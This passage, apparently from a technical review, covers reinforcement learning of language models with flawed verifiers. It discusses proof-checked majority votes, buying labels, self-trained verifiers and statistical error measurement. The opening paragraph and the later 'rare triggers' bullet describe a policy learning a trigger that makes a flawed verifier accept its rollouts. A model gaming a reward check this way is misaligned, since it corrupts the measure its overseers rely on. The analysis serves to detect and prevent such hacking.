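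In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once it did so in every rollout, the flawed verifier accepted them all, so every advantage on its steps was zero and the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. A shorter run with only the perfect verifier might therefore have worked about as well. The flawed verifier could also no longer be used to measure progress, since it accepted every rollout.

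### Proof checks on the majority answer

Majority-vote training can apply a trusted check to only the answer that won the vote. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) samples eight rollouts per question and translates the question and the winning answer into a formal statement. It then searches for a proof, which the proof checker Lean verifies. If a proof passes, rollouts with the winning answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

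Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement matches the original question. The whole Lean procedure had a precision of 84.5% and a true positive rate of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a language-model judge. If both judged the same answers, the Lean procedure accepted about half as many wrong ones.

A check can fail because the winning answer is wrong or because the translation or proof search failed. In either case, Chen and colleagues use a substitute reward that gives the winning answer slightly less than zero and divides the rest among the other answers according to their popularity. Suppose four rollouts give the winning answer, three share a second answer and one gives a third. The rewards are −0.0025 for the winning answer, +0.086 for the second and −0.248 for the third. After normalization, the advantages are about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. Training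 therefore favors the second answer, which nobody has checked either.

Chen and colleagues compared this substitute with simpler ones. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general abilities.

| Reward when the proof check fails | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute reward | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| 0 for every rollout | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
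| 1 for the winning answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| No proof checks (majority vote) | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| No proof checks (correct answer key) | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Policies trained with the substitute reward did about as well as those trained with a correct answer key. In the third row, the winning answer earns 1 whether or not the check succeeds. This is the same reward as in a plain majority vote, yet the scores are up to 7 points lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse, but this doesn't explain why the plain vote did better. One run may have collapsed before the other by chance, or the two versions may have differed in some other way. Either explanation makes the smaller differences in the table less certain.

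The method needs only one proof search per question, but it works only for questions that a program can translate into formal statements.

### Buying labels for selected questions

Where formal proofs aren't possible, people can supply the correct answers to some of the questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which labeling 20% of the questions prevented collapse if the researchers chose them deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. One likely reason is that a label changes the rewards only if the majority answer is wrong. On MATH-500, where Liao and colleagues' plain majority vote was wrong on about 26% of questions, roughly three quarters of labels for randomly chosen questions would have matched the majority answer.

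### Training a better verifier

A model that overlooks a mistake in a solution may find it when given a correct solution to compare. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this to train a verifier. One copy of the model gets the attempt and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback. A second copy gets only the attempt and learns to produce the same output, with an additional reward for correct verdicts. The trained verifier does not need reference solutions.

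Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and used it to train a policy. The policy attempts a question, then revises its answer using the verifier's feedback, possibly several times. Mistaken feedback can lead the policy to a wrong answer, but the policy can't earn a reward by getting the verifier to accept one, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key.

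One experiment started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Training with feedback raised its first-attempt accuracy, measured without feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts. Additional RLVR for the same number of steps brought no gain.

Much of this improvement did not require the trained verifier. Across both problem sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the policy gave itself feedback. The trained verifier helped more when the policy could revise its answers at test time. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-feedback.

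The method relies on an answer key throughout, so it does not solve the problem of a weak verifier that supplies the reward. Wu and Raghunathan also ran only one round of verifier training followed by policy training. In Li and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, where the verifier helped choose the pseudo-labels, a frozen verifier became less accurate as the policy changed.

### Measuring the verifier before and during training

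To choose a repair, researchers need to know which errors the verifier makes on the policy's own answers. Before training, they can sample answers from the policy, label them with a trusted method and compare those labels with the verifier's.

Suppose a sample contains 50 correct and 300 incorrect rollouts, and the verifier accepts 51.5% of the correct ones and 23.5% of the incorrect ones. These are the rates of Liao and colleagues' verifier, so J is 0.28. The standard error is

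√(0.515 · 0.485 / 50 + 0.235 · 0.765 / 300) = 0.075

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, which gives J = 0.28 ± 0.15. The verifier is very likely better than a coin toss, but J could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.43. A backward correction would have to multiply the rewards by a factor somewhere between 2 and 8.

Almost 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 50 correct rollouts. Labeling another 300 incorrect ones would hardly change the interval, but labeling another 50 correct ones would narrow it to ±0.11. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, so each rollout should come from a different question. If the sample consisted of groups of eight with the 0.53 correlation Xin measured, the interval could widen to about ±0.32 and include zero.

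The error rates can change as the policy learns, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting the true reward alongside the training reward. With 200 labeled rollouts per checkpoint, the estimate of the true reward is accurate to within about 7 points, which would be enough to notice a collapse like the one in Huang and colleagues' run.

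A single estimate of J before training would miss several of the problems that have done the most damage:

- **Rare triggers.** If one rollout in 1,000 contains a trigger, a sample of 350 has a 70% chance of containing none. Even a trigger that does appear adds only one false positive to the roughly 70 others in the example.
- **Errors on particular questions.** With one rollout per question, the sample can't show that J is negative on some questions and positive on others.
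- **Wrong answers that many rollouts share.** The overall FPR doesn't show whether the verifier favors a common wrong answer that could win a weighted vote.
- **Mistakes in the answer key.** If the labels come from the same key that the verifier uses, a wrong entry makes both of them wrong in the same way.

Repeated measurements would reveal a trigger once it had spread, and reading the wrongly accepted answers could show what they have in common. To find errors in the answer key, someone has to solve a sample of the questions independently.
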